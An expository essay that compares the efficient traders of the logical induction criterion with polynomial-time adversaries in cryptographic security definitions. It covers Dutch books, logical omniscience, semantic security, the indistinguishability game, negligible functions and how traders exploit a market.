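# Efficient traders in the logical induction criterion compared with adversaries in cryptography

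## Background: judging a system by the opponents it withstands

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed the logical induction criterion, a standard for the probabilities that a reasoner, usually a computer program, gives to mathematical statements. Probabilities meet the criterion if no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. Cryptographers, who study how to protect information against hostile parties, judge their schemes in a similar way. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can break it, with both "efficient" and "break" defined exactly. They call the attacker an adversary, meaning any algorithm within a stated resource limit that tries to make a system fail a stated test.

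The two fields came to this kind of definition from different problems. In cryptography, suppose two people share a secret key and one sends the other an encrypted message while an eavesdropper listens. If the key is n bits long, there are 2^n possible keys, and an eavesdropper with unlimited time can try them all until one turns the message into readable text. A key as long as everything the two people ever send prevents this, but such keys are too cumbersome for most uses. In most practical schemes, the eavesdropper therefore has enough information to recover the message and lacks only the computing time, so any useful definition of secrecy has to state how much computing the eavesdropper can do.

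Uncertainty about mathematics is odd in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine someone who knows what program a computer is running but is unsure of its output. The input might depend on a coin toss the person did not see, in which case no amount of thinking will help. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, in which case the person has all the information needed but has not had time to work out the answer. This second kind of uncertainty is logical uncertainty, and people have it whenever they have a hunch about an open conjecture. Some hunches are better than others. If n is large and nobody has an efficient way to predict the digits of π, 10% seems a sensible probability for "the nth digit of π is a 7". Being nearly certain, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit is a 9 seems like a mistake. A theory of logical uncertainty must explain why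 the first judgment is better than the second, even though π contains nothing random and each statement is either true or false.

### Polynomial time and "sufficiently large n"

Computer scientists measure a procedure's efficiency by how its number of steps grows with the size n of the input, for instance the number of digits. A procedure runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n bounds its running time, and this is the usual formal criterion for "efficient". Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* illustrates it with multiplication and factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Factoring an n-digit binary number by trying every possible divisor takes about 2^n steps. At n = 100, the multiplication needs about 10,000 steps and the search about 10^30, which would take roughly 40 trillion years at a billion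 steps per second. Doubling n quadruples the number of steps in the multiplication but squares the number in the search. Faster factoring methods exist, but the fastest that Aaronson reports for ordinary computers still counts as inefficient, and much of the internet's cryptography has long relied on the conjecture that ordinary computers cannot factor efficiently.

Efficiency is defined by polynomial time, rather than by a specific bound such as n², partly because the details of the machine hardly affect whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time (quantum computers are the notable possible exception). Another reason is that a polynomial-time procedure that calls another polynomial-time procedure as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time overall. Proofs in both cryptography and the theory of logical induction rely on this because they constantly build one opponent out of another.

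The line between efficient and inefficient procedures has an obvious weakness, which Aaronson concedes. A procedure that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential and so officially inefficient, while one that takes n^10000 steps counts as efficient. Yet the first is far faster for any input that a person will ever meet, and becomes slower only when n passes about 31 trillion. Theorists say that the exponential procedure is slower "for all sufficiently large n", which means that there is some number N such that it is slower for every n from N onwards. N can be calculated in this example, but in general the phrase means only that N exists, and N may be enormous or unknown. In their standard forms, security in cryptography and the good behaviour that follows from the logical induction criterion are likewise guaranteed only from some point onwards.

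Polynomial time also cannot sort single questions into easy and hard, because a program can store the answer to any one question and print it. Aaronson applies this point to a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since it is 40² − 3², but get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson's solution is to treat each question as a member of an infinite family of similar ones. A person may then, without contradiction, have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

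### Probabilities as prices

Testing probabilities by betting requires turning them into offers to trade. Suppose a share pays $1 if a given sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence probability p will buy or sell this share for p dollars, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. A buyer at price q gains 1 − q if the sentence is true and loses q if it is false, so the reasoner expects to gain p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q by buying. When q = p, this is zero, and the reasoner is indifferent between buying and selling.

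Some sets of prices guarantee a loss whatever the facts turn out to be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person has 75% confidence in a claim and 30% confidence in its negation. This person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 either way. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the person but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea in the 1920s and 1930s to defend the laws of probability, because anyone whose prices break those laws is open to a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that prices which obey the laws are safe from any finite Dutch book.

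Philosophers have raised many objections to the Dutch book argument as an argument about how people ought to think. A person with inconsistent prices can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookie clever enough to profit. These objections have less force when the bets serve only to define a standard. We can call a set of prices defective because a winning strategy against it exists, even if nobody uses that strategy, just as an engineer can call a lock weak without expecting a burglary.

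### The demand for logical omniscience

A more serious difficulty is that the classical ban on Dutch books rules out uncertainty about mathematics. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then the statement that it is a 7 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the reasoner must give the statement probability 0. In neither case can the reasoner assign the sensible-looking probability of 10%.

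Suppose a reasoner who has not computed the digit prices each of the ten statements "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9" at 10 cents. The prices add up to $1, so they look faultless. A bookie who has computed the digit buys the share in the true statement for 10 cents and sells the reasoner the other nine for 90 cents. When the shares pay out, the reasoner owes $1 on the share it sold and collects nothing on the nine it bought. It has lost $1.80, and the classical theory counts this loss as certain because the digit could not have been different. A bookie who had secretly seen a coin toss could also take the reasoner's money, but those bets would have lost had the coin landed the other way, so they would not form a Dutch book. A bookie can make a Dutch book against a reasoner by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner is therefore safe from every Dutch book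 only if it is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it already accepts.

How much the classical ban demands depends somewhat on how one writes the laws. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Susan Vineberg distinguishes versions that require certainty about every logical truth from a version that requires it only for tautologies, the sentences that are true purely because of words like "and", "or" and "not". Nobody can check in general whether the stronger requirement is met, since no procedure decides for an arbitrary sentence whether it is a logical truth. Even the weaker requirement is harsh. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a student who has just learned truth tables and meets the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, a tautology that can be proved with a four-row table. Under the classical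 ban, the student is irrational for being unsure before filling in the rows, though few people would say so.

### Two requests for a weaker ban

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), replacing logical possibility with what he called personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone if they do not know it to be false. Hacking deliberately allowed for a person who knows p, and knows that p implies q, but does not know q because they have never put the two together. He also restricted the bookie, who may know no more than the person betting.

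Pettigrew restates the idea in terms of possible worlds, which makes it easy to apply to the digit of π. A set of bets now counts against a person only if it loses money in every world that the person has not yet ruled out. The reasoner with ten prices of 10 cents has ruled out none of the ten digits. The bookie's bets cost the reasoner $1.80 in one of those ten worlds but earn the reasoner 20 cents in each of the other nine, so the 10% probability is allowed. Pettigrew still requires omniscience of ideal agents, those with no limits on computation or memory.

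In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), Ellery Eells argued that Hacking had weakened the ban on inconsistency too far. If the bookie knows no more than the person does, a person who has overlooked an inconsistency will face only bookies who have overlooked it too. The ban then covers only inconsistencies that people know they have, so careless people can easily comply. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly object that proposals to relax the laws until someone has proved the relevant implication don't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof. Under Hacking's rule, a baseless 95% for "the 10^100th digit is a 9" is as acceptable as 10%, provided that the probabilities of the other digits shrink to match.

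Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's 1983 alternative, which required omniscience only about the tautologies of a restricted language. Garber's proposal required a rational person to be certain of these tautologies, however long and complicated, but allowed them to be ignorant of something as simple as "for all x, if x is F then x is F". Eells concluded that the boundary between the logical facts a rational person must recognize and those they may miss should depend on how complex the facts are, or else that rationality should come in degrees, depending on where a person's boundary lies. He did not try to construct the measure of complexity this would require.

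Garrabrant and colleagues took up the request with the tools of complexity theory, and they credit Aaronson's essay as one inspiration. Their solution differs from what Eells had in mind because it limits the computing a bookie can use to produce the bets and does not grade individual facts by difficulty. They could hardly have used polynomial time to grade facts, since it does not apply to single questions. A bookie whose program happens to contain the 87,653rd digit of π is efficient and will collect its $1.80. The criterion allows this because it forbids only winnings that grow without limit over an endless series of days, and to achieve those a bookie needs a method that keeps working on new statements. The exact limit on computing can also be adjusted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use polynomial time in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*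 but remark that the choice is not crucial to the definition.

Under both the cryptographic definition of security and the logical induction criterion, a system is good if no opponent in a stated class can beat it. An encryption scheme is secure if no polynomial-time attacker, even a randomized one, can learn about the hidden message with more than a negligible advantage over blind guessing. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key grows. A reasoner's probabilities satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profit by betting against them while risking only limited losses.

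## The adversary in cryptography

### Secrecy against an enemy with unlimited time

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defined secrecy without limiting the attacker's computing power. The attacker has unlimited time and manpower and intercepts a ciphertext, or encrypted message. He knows the encryption method and how likely each possible message was before the interception, but not which key the sender picked. Secrecy is perfect if the interception leaves all of those probabilities unchanged.

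Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, give an example of what perfect secrecy rules out. An eavesdropper knows that a message is either "attack at dawn" or "attack at dusk" and considers the two equally likely. Suppose that 800 of the possible keys encrypt the first message to the intercepted ciphertext, and 600 encrypt the second message to it. "Dawn" is then the better guess, with a probability of 800/1400, or about 57%. Perfect secrecy requires the two counts to be equal for every pair of messages and every ciphertext.

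The one-time pad achieves this. Its key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. For any message and any ciphertext of the same length, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext, so seeing the ciphertext doesn't change how likely each message is.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. If there are fewer keys, an enemy can decrypt an intercepted ciphertext with every key in turn, and at least one message will never appear among the results. That message cannot have produced the ciphertext, so the enemy can rule it out, which changes its probability. Two people who want to exchange a one-gigabyte video with perfect secrecy must therefore first agree on a one-gigabyte key.

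Shannon thought this requirement worth meeting for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or when the only possible messages are "yes" and "no". For everything else he turned to what he called practical secrecy, which he measured by the work needed to break a system. The number of keys is a poor guide to how much work that is. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, and a machine testing a million keys per second would need trillions of years to find the right one. Yet people solve such ciphers by counting how often each letter occurs. Shannon concluded that a designer must be sure no method will break the system easily, including methods nobody has thought of yet. He suggested building ciphers that an enemy could break only by solving some problem known to be laborious, but he found these ideas too hard to define precisely enough to prove theorems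 about them.

### What counts as a break

Complexity theory later made precise definitions possible. Katz and Lindell stress in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that these definitions limit the adversary's resources but assume nothing about its strategy.

Specifying what counts as a break is hard. Katz and Lindell often ask students to define secure encryption, and many begin by requiring that no adversary can find the key. A scheme that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted would meet this requirement. Students then suggest that no adversary should be able to recover the message, but a scheme could satisfy this while revealing 90% of the text. Even a scheme that hides every character might leak whether the salary in an employment contract is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell end with the requirement that no adversary can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext.

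Goldwasser and Micali (1984) made this idea precise in *Probabilistic Encryption*, calling it semantic security. A scheme is semantically secure if an efficient adversary can work out no more about the message with the ciphertext than without it. They described this as Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with polynomially bounded resources.

Goldwasser and Micali were writing about public-key encryption, in which a receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps a second key for decrypting. Semantic security is impossible in this setting if each message has only one ciphertext, since an eavesdropper can encrypt a guess with the published key and compare. They therefore made encryption random, so that every message has many possible ciphertexts. In their scheme the receiver publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square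 modulo N (no square leaves remainder y when divided by N). To send the bit 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x² modulo N. To send a 1, the sender sends yx² modulo N. A simple test exposes two thirds of all non-squares even to someone who does not know the primes, so the receiver picks a y that the test does not expose. The receiver, who knows the primes, can easily tell squares from the remaining non-squares, and the scheme's security rests on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can do so without the primes.

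### The indistinguishability game

Goldwasser and Micali also gave a second definition, which turns on whether an adversary can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. Cryptographers now usually present this as a game between the adversary and a challenger, a fixed procedure that stands in for the honest user of the scheme. In the version for chosen-plaintext attacks, where the adversary can obtain encryptions of messages it picks, the game runs as follows:

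1. The challenger runs the scheme's key generator, which takes a number n called the security parameter, and keeps the resulting key k secret.
2. The adversary, which knows n and every detail of the scheme except k, sends messages of its choice and receives their encryptions under k. It may base each query on the answers to earlier ones.
3. The adversary sends two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
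4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1, and returns an encryption of m_b under k.
5. The adversary may make further queries, including for m₀ and m₁ themselves. It then outputs a guess b′ and wins if b′ = b.

Because the adversary picks the two messages, a scheme that is secure in this game protects even the pair that is easiest to tell apart. The messages must be equally long because ciphertexts usually reveal length, so a secure scheme can still leak information through length. Boneh and Shoup note that TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, does nothing to hide message lengths, and that researchers have used lengths to learn private data that people typed into an online tax-filing system.

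The queries make security much harder to achieve. If a scheme always encrypts a message in the same way, the adversary can ask for an encryption of m₀ in step 5 and check whether it matches the challenge. A one-time pad gives perfect secrecy for one message, but if the key is reused, the adversary can learn it with a single query, by asking for the encryption of a string of zeros, and then win with certainty. Goldreich explains in *Foundations of Cryptography* that the definition for public-key schemes differs only in that the adversary also receives the encryption key. The adversary can then encrypt messages itself and doesn't need queries.

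### Who may play

Boneh and Shoup compare the security parameter n to a dial. A user who turns it up gets longer keys and slower encryption, but also more resistance to attack. In the simplest case, n is the number of bits in the key. By convention, every algorithm in the game receives n as a string of n ones, so that time polynomial in the length of the input means time polynomial in n.

The standard adversary is a probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) algorithm. It is a single program that plays the game at every value of n, may toss coins, and runs in time below some fixed polynomial in n. The time limit also bounds the number of queries it can make, since each query takes at least one step.

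Some definitions allow a stronger adversary. Goldwasser and Micali used circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates, and let the adversary have a different circuit for each n, provided the number of gates grows only polynomially. Such an adversary can have useful facts about each key length built in, even facts that no program could compute quickly. They chose circuits because a theorem about programs might show only that each program fails once keys exceed some length that depends on the program. An eavesdropper may choose the program after the user has published a key, so the user cannot tell from such a theorem how long the key should be. With circuits, one can instead ask how large the smallest successful circuit is at each key length. Goldwasser and Micali added that their theorems would hold in essentially the same way for PPT adversaries.

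### Advantage and negligible functions

An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and guesses wins the game half the time. Its advantage is therefore the distance between its chance of winning and one half:

Adv(n) = |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|.

The probability is over the key, the hidden bit and all other random choices that the scheme and the adversary make. The formula takes the absolute value because reversing the guesses of an adversary that is usually wrong gives one that is usually right. In the example of dawn and dusk, if 800 keys decrypted each ciphertext to one message and 600 decrypted it to the other, an adversary that always picked the message with more keys would have an advantage of about 0.07.

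Many proofs use a second measure, the gap |p₁ − p₀|, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the adversary outputs 1 when the hidden bit is 0 and 1, respectively. The adversary wins with probability ½(1 − p₀) + ½p₁ = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀), so the gap is twice the advantage.

An adversary can guess the key of any practical scheme and occasionally be right, so the definition requires its advantage to be negligible rather than zero. A function f is negligible if for every c > 0 there is a number n₀ such that |f(n)| < 1/n^c for all n ≥ n₀. The function 2^−n is negligible. For example, it drops below 1/n^10 at n = 59 and stays below it from then on, and it does the same for any larger power at some later n. The function 1/n^100 is tiny for every realistic n but is not negligible, because it never drops below 1/n^101. The bound must also hold for every sufficiently large n, so a function that equals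 2^−n when n is odd and 1/n when n is even, an example from Boneh and Shoup, is not negligible.

The full statement of security is then:

For every PPT adversary A and every c > 0, there is an n₀ such that for all n ≥ n₀, the advantage of A at n is less than 1/n^c.

In the definition, "there is an n₀" comes after "for every adversary", so n₀ may be different for each adversary. If a single n₀ had to work for all adversaries, no scheme with short keys could be secure. For any proposed n₀, some adversary would try every key when n equals n₀ and guess blindly at all other lengths. The search takes an enormous number of steps, but only at one value of n, so the adversary still counts as polynomial-time.

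### Why "polynomial" goes with "negligible"

An adversary with a small chance of success can try again. If each try succeeds with probability ε, the chance that at least one of t tries succeeds is at most tε. A useful definition of "too small to matter" must therefore include only probabilities that stay small when multiplied by the number of tries an adversary can make.

Suppose an adversary makes 2^40 tries, about 1.1 trillion, and each succeeds with probability 2^−128, like a guess at a 128-bit key. At a million tries per second this takes nearly 13 days, and the total chance of success is at most 2^40 × 2^−128 = 2^−88, or about 3 in 10^27. Now suppose each try succeeds with probability 1/n² and the adversary makes n³ independent tries. For n = 128, the chance per try is 1 in 16,384, and the 2,097,152 tries take about two seconds at the same speed. The adversary can expect 128 successes,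 and the probability of having none is roughly e^−128, which is less than 1 in 10^55. The expected number of successes is n, so increasing n makes the second scheme less secure.

A polynomial times a negligible function is negligible. Suppose the number of tries is at most n^d for large n, and ε(n) is negligible. For any c, the definition of negligible with exponent c + d gives ε(n) < 1/n^(c+d) for all large enough n, so the product of ε(n) and the number of tries is less than 1/n^c. Conversely, if the chance of success on each try is not negligible, then for some c it is at least 1/n^c at infinitely many values of n. When such an n is large, n^(c+1) independent tries will almost certainly produce a success. If cryptographers had set the threshold at a fixed power such as 1/n^10, a polynomial-time adversary could have overcome it by repetition.

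Security proofs that break a large task into many small ones depend on the fact that a non-negligible gap is still non-negligible after division by a polynomial. Goldwasser and Micali used this to show that their scheme, which encrypts one bit at a time, is secure for long messages. Suppose an adversary outputs 1 with probability 0.7 on encryptions of one 1,000-bit message and with probability 0.5 on encryptions of another. Changing one bit at a time turns the first message into the second in at most 1,000 steps. The probability falls by 0.2 in total, so at least one step must change it by 0.0002 or more. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit, so the adversary is detecting, slightly better than chance, whether one number is a square modulo N. Multiplying that number by random squares gives fresh versions of the same question, and on the order of 1/0.0002², or 25 million,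 answers are enough to settle it reliably. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can recognize squares modulo N. The same argument works for messages of any polynomial length.

### Two definitions, one notion of security

A scheme is secure in the indistinguishability game if and only if it is semantically secure. This equivalence holds even though the game involves only two messages and one bit, while semantic security covers every fact about a message drawn from any distribution.

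Goldreich states semantic security as follows. For every PPT algorithm A there is a PPT algorithm A′ such that, for every distribution of messages m of polynomial length, every pair of functions f and h whose outputs are not too long, every positive polynomial p and all sufficiently large n,

Pr[A outputs f(m), given the ciphertext, the length of m and h(m)] < Pr[A′ outputs f(m), given only the length of m and h(m)] + 1/p(n).

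Here f(m) is the information the adversary wants, and h(m) is whatever it already knew about the message. Neither function has to be computable.

One half of the equivalence is that semantic security implies security in the game. Suppose a scheme fails the game, so some adversary can tell encryptions of m₀ from encryptions of m₁ with an advantage that is not negligible. Consider a sender who chooses between these two messages by tossing a coin, and let f(m) be 0 for m₀ and 1 for m₁. Since the messages have the same length, no algorithm can guess f(m) with probability above one half without seeing the ciphertext. The adversary can use the ciphertext to guess f(m) with a non-negligible advantage, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

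For the other half, suppose the scheme passes the game and take any algorithm A that tries to learn f(m) from a ciphertext. The matching algorithm A′ generates a key and encrypts a dummy message, a string of ones as long as m. It gives A this ciphertext, the length of m and h(m), and outputs whatever A outputs. If A makes queries, A′ can answer them because it has the key. Suppose A did noticeably better with the real ciphertext than A′ does. Then for at least one message m, A would output f(m) noticeably more often on encryptions of m than on encryptions of the dummy. An adversary could then win the game noticeably more often than by chance by submitting m and the dummy, running A on the challenge, and guessing m if A outputs f(m). Since the scheme passes the game, A cannot do noticeably better than A′. The adversary needs both m and f(m), even though f may be hard to compute. If adversaries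 are circuits, they can have both values built in for each n, but the proof takes more work for PPT adversaries.

Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1984 that a scheme that is secure in the game is also semantically secure. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, Sloan (1986) showed that their two definitions and a third by Andrew Yao are equivalent. Katz and Lindell regard such results as evidence that a definition captures the intended idea, and compare them with Alan Turing's arguments for his definition of computation.

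A reduction is an argument that turns one successful adversary into another, and Boneh and Shoup illustrate it with a gambler. An online casino draws a random number r from 0 to 36 and publishes an encryption of r before the player bets. The player bets $1 on high, low, even or odd, and receives $2 after a win. Zero always loses, so without the ciphertext the player wins with probability 18/37, or about 48.65%. Suppose some efficient player could use the ciphertext to win with a different probability q. An adversary in the indistinguishability game could then draw r itself, submit r and 0 as its two messages, show the challenge to the player and check whether the player's bet wins against r. If the challenge encrypts r, the bet wins with probability q. If it encrypts 0, the player has learned nothing about r and wins with probability exactly 18/37. The difference between q and 18/37 is twice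 the adversary's advantage, so it must be negligible for a secure scheme. The player would need to raise the chance of winning by 1/74, or about 1.35 percentage points, to break even, and any given efficient player will fail to do this once n is large enough.

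## The trader in the logical induction criterion

The opponent in the logical induction criterion is a trader. Unlike the casino's customer, who bets on one number at fixed odds, the trader can bet every day, forever, on any sentences of a formal language, at prices the reasoner sets each day. It is harder to say when the trader has won, because some of the sentences won't be proved for a very long time and others never will be. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's bets each day based on the theorems known by that day.

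### Markets, theorems and worlds

The definition starts from a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A pricing gives every sentence of the language a price, a fraction between 0 and 1. A market is an infinite sequence of pricings, one for each day, that a single program can compute. The price of a sentence φ on day n is written P_n(φ), and the reasoner behind the market must buy or sell any number of shares in φ at that price. The definition doesn't limit the program's running time or require sensible prices, so a market may price every sentence at 1/2 forever.

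Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even", with a long row of ones, to explain why the reasoner has to write its beliefs down. Anyone who knows what "even" means can find out whether the sentence is true, but has to stop and count. Daily lists of prices separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could infer with more computing. Garrabrant and colleagues picture these lists as a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence, where the reasoner works on one new column a day.

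The theorems come from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. The set D_n represents everything proved by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A deductive process could also be a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

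A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and obeys the rules for "and", "or", "not" and the other Boolean connectives. These rules are weak because they treat a sentence such as "1+1=2", or one that begins "there is a number x such that", as an indivisible unit that may be true or false until the published theorems settle it. On the first day there may well be plausible worlds in which 1+1=2 is false, and others in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both 7 and 8.

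This loose notion of consistency is useful because a program can check it with a truth table, given a finite list of sentences and the theorems published so far. No program can decide in general whether a world agrees with everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. If the deductive process eventually publishes enough theorems, including the logical axioms that govern "all" and "some", the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly those consistent with the axioms.

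### Trading strategies

A trading strategy for day n is a finite list of sentences, each paired with a formula for the number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling. The formula can use the price of any sentence on day n or earlier. It combines these prices with constant fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and computing 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. For example, the formula max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) gives 0.3 shares if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ cost 20 cents on day 7. If the two prices were swapped, it would give 0 shares.

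A trader buys and sells at the day's prices, and its strategy also records the cash paid or received. Buying three shares of φ at 40 cents and selling two of ψ at 30 cents costs $1.20 − $0.60, or 60 cents. Every trade is an even exchange at the market's prices, so a trader profits only where those prices are mistaken or inconsistent.

One strategy in the paper profits from a market that prices φ differently from "not not φ". It buys P_n(not not φ) − P_n(φ) shares of φ and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ". If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 55 cents, the strategy buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ" for 8.25 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel out and the trader keeps 2.25 cents. If "not not φ" is cheaper, the number of shares is negative, so the strategy sells φ and buys "not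 not φ", again at a profit.

A trader is an infinite sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficient if some program, given the day number n, writes out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program receives only n. In the formal definition, prices enter only after the program has finished, when someone substitutes them into the strategy's formulas to work out how many shares to trade. This is easy to miss because Garrabrant and colleagues also describe traders informally as people who look at the price history, think for a while and place their orders.

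The program can run any computation that fits into its time limit and write the result into the strategy's formulas as a constant. For example, it can search for proofs, rerun the deductive process or, if there is time, use a copy of the market's program to recompute prices from the distant past. One of the traders in the paper's proofs uses a slow search to find out which of its old investments can no longer lose money, and then writes a 0 or a 1 into its formulas for each.

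Only the trader's formulas can use recent prices, because the trader may not have time to recompute them. The formulas can only do arithmetic. A formula can specify buying one share for every cent by which the price of φ falls short of 50 cents, since this is 100 × max(0, 0.5 − P_n(φ)), but it cannot specify buying a share whenever the tenth decimal place of the price is odd. The trader does not have to compute the prices that its formulas use, however long the market's program took to compute them.

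A trader's next trade may depend on how many shares it already holds, which in turn depends on earlier prices that its program does not receive as input. The program therefore writes the formulas for all earlier trades into today's strategy. This makes strategies longer every day, but their length grows only polynomially. The online essay *bounded oracle induction* describes a variant of the theory that merges the program with the formulas it writes.

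### Why strategies must be continuous

The formulas allow only continuous operations, so a small change in the prices changes the number of shares only a little. A strategy cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues impose this restriction because of sentences that refer to the market itself. Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that computes the market's prices, so a method from the logician Kurt Gödel yields a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents.

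Suppose that a trader could buy one share of χ if the price that day is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. If the reasoner sets the price at 30 cents, then χ is true and the trader gains 70 cents. If the reasoner sets it at 60 cents, then χ is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for 60 cents. The reasoner loses at least 50 cents at any price. Since there is a sentence like χ for each day, the trader can repeat the trade, waiting each time until the deductive process has settled the previous bet. It would never have more than 50 cents at risk, and its winnings would grow without limit. No reasoner could avoid these losses, so a criterion that allowed this trader would be impossible to meet.

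A continuous strategy can only approximate the trader. It might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and trade 100 × (0.5 − P_n(χ)) shares in between. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, so the reasoner can choose that price and lose nothing. If a continuous strategy for one sentence buys at some price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. If it buys at every price, the reasoner can set the price at $1, and the trader cannot gain because no share is ever worth more; if it sells at every price, the reasoner can set the price at $0. For strategies that trade many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm that meets the criterion depends on this.

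One can read the restriction as letting traders see prices only with finite precision. Suppose each sentence in a series is true exactly when its price on its own day is below some threshold, such as 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that in any market that meets the criterion, the prices of these paradoxical sentences approach the threshold, until no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of it they will fall on.

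The same device appears in work on forecasting, where a forecaster announces a probability each day and then learns whether the event happened. The statistician Philip Dawid had shown that no fixed method of forecasting can be reliable on every sequence of events. In his counterexample, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every other forecast is too high. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first published in 2005) tests forecasts by having a gambler bet against them. Before each forecast, the gambler must announce how much they would bet at every possible forecast, and this amount must be a continuous function of the forecast.

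Vovk and colleagues proved that if the gambler's bet varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can prevent the gambler's capital from ever growing, whatever happens. The forecaster looks for a probability at which the bet is zero. If there is none, the gambler bets in the same direction at every probability, so the forecaster can make winning impossible by forecasting 1 or 0. In Dawid's example these forecasts approach 0.5, and an observer who can measure them only with finite precision never detects that they are unreliable. According to Vovk and colleagues, a forecaster who must also withstand discontinuous tests seems to need randomness.

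### Exploiting a market

A trader's net worth depends on the world in which one values its shares. Let T_i(φ) be the number of shares of φ that it buys on day i, and let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. Its net worth on day n in W is then

the sum, over all days i ≤ n and all sentences φ, of T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)).

A share bought for 40 cents adds 60 cents to a trader's net worth in worlds where the share's sentence is true and subtracts 40 cents in the others. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above, meaning that its losses have a fixed limit and its gains have none.

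Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose that the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$49.50. On day 100 those worlds are no longer plausible. The trader has now paid $50 for 100 shares worth $1 each, so its net worth is $50 in every plausible world, and it rises by 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because it never had more than $49.50 at risk and its gains have no limit. Its program is very simple, since it outputs "buy one share of 1+1=2" every day.

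Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Let A and B be two sentences such that Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. The possible results are as follows:

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $20 | +$15 |
| Only A true | $10 | +$5 |
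| Only B true | $10 | +$5 |
| Neither true | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", the worlds in the last row are no longer plausible, and the shares are worth at least $5 more than they cost. If prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every day, the trader exploits the market. A reasoner who had to pay only for published sentences would never pay anything on these shares, because neither A nor B is ever published. The gain still counts under the definition, because shares are valued in plausible worlds, whether or not they ever pay out. If B is "not A", the purchase is an ordinary Dutch book, and the trader does not have to wait for a publication because exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world.

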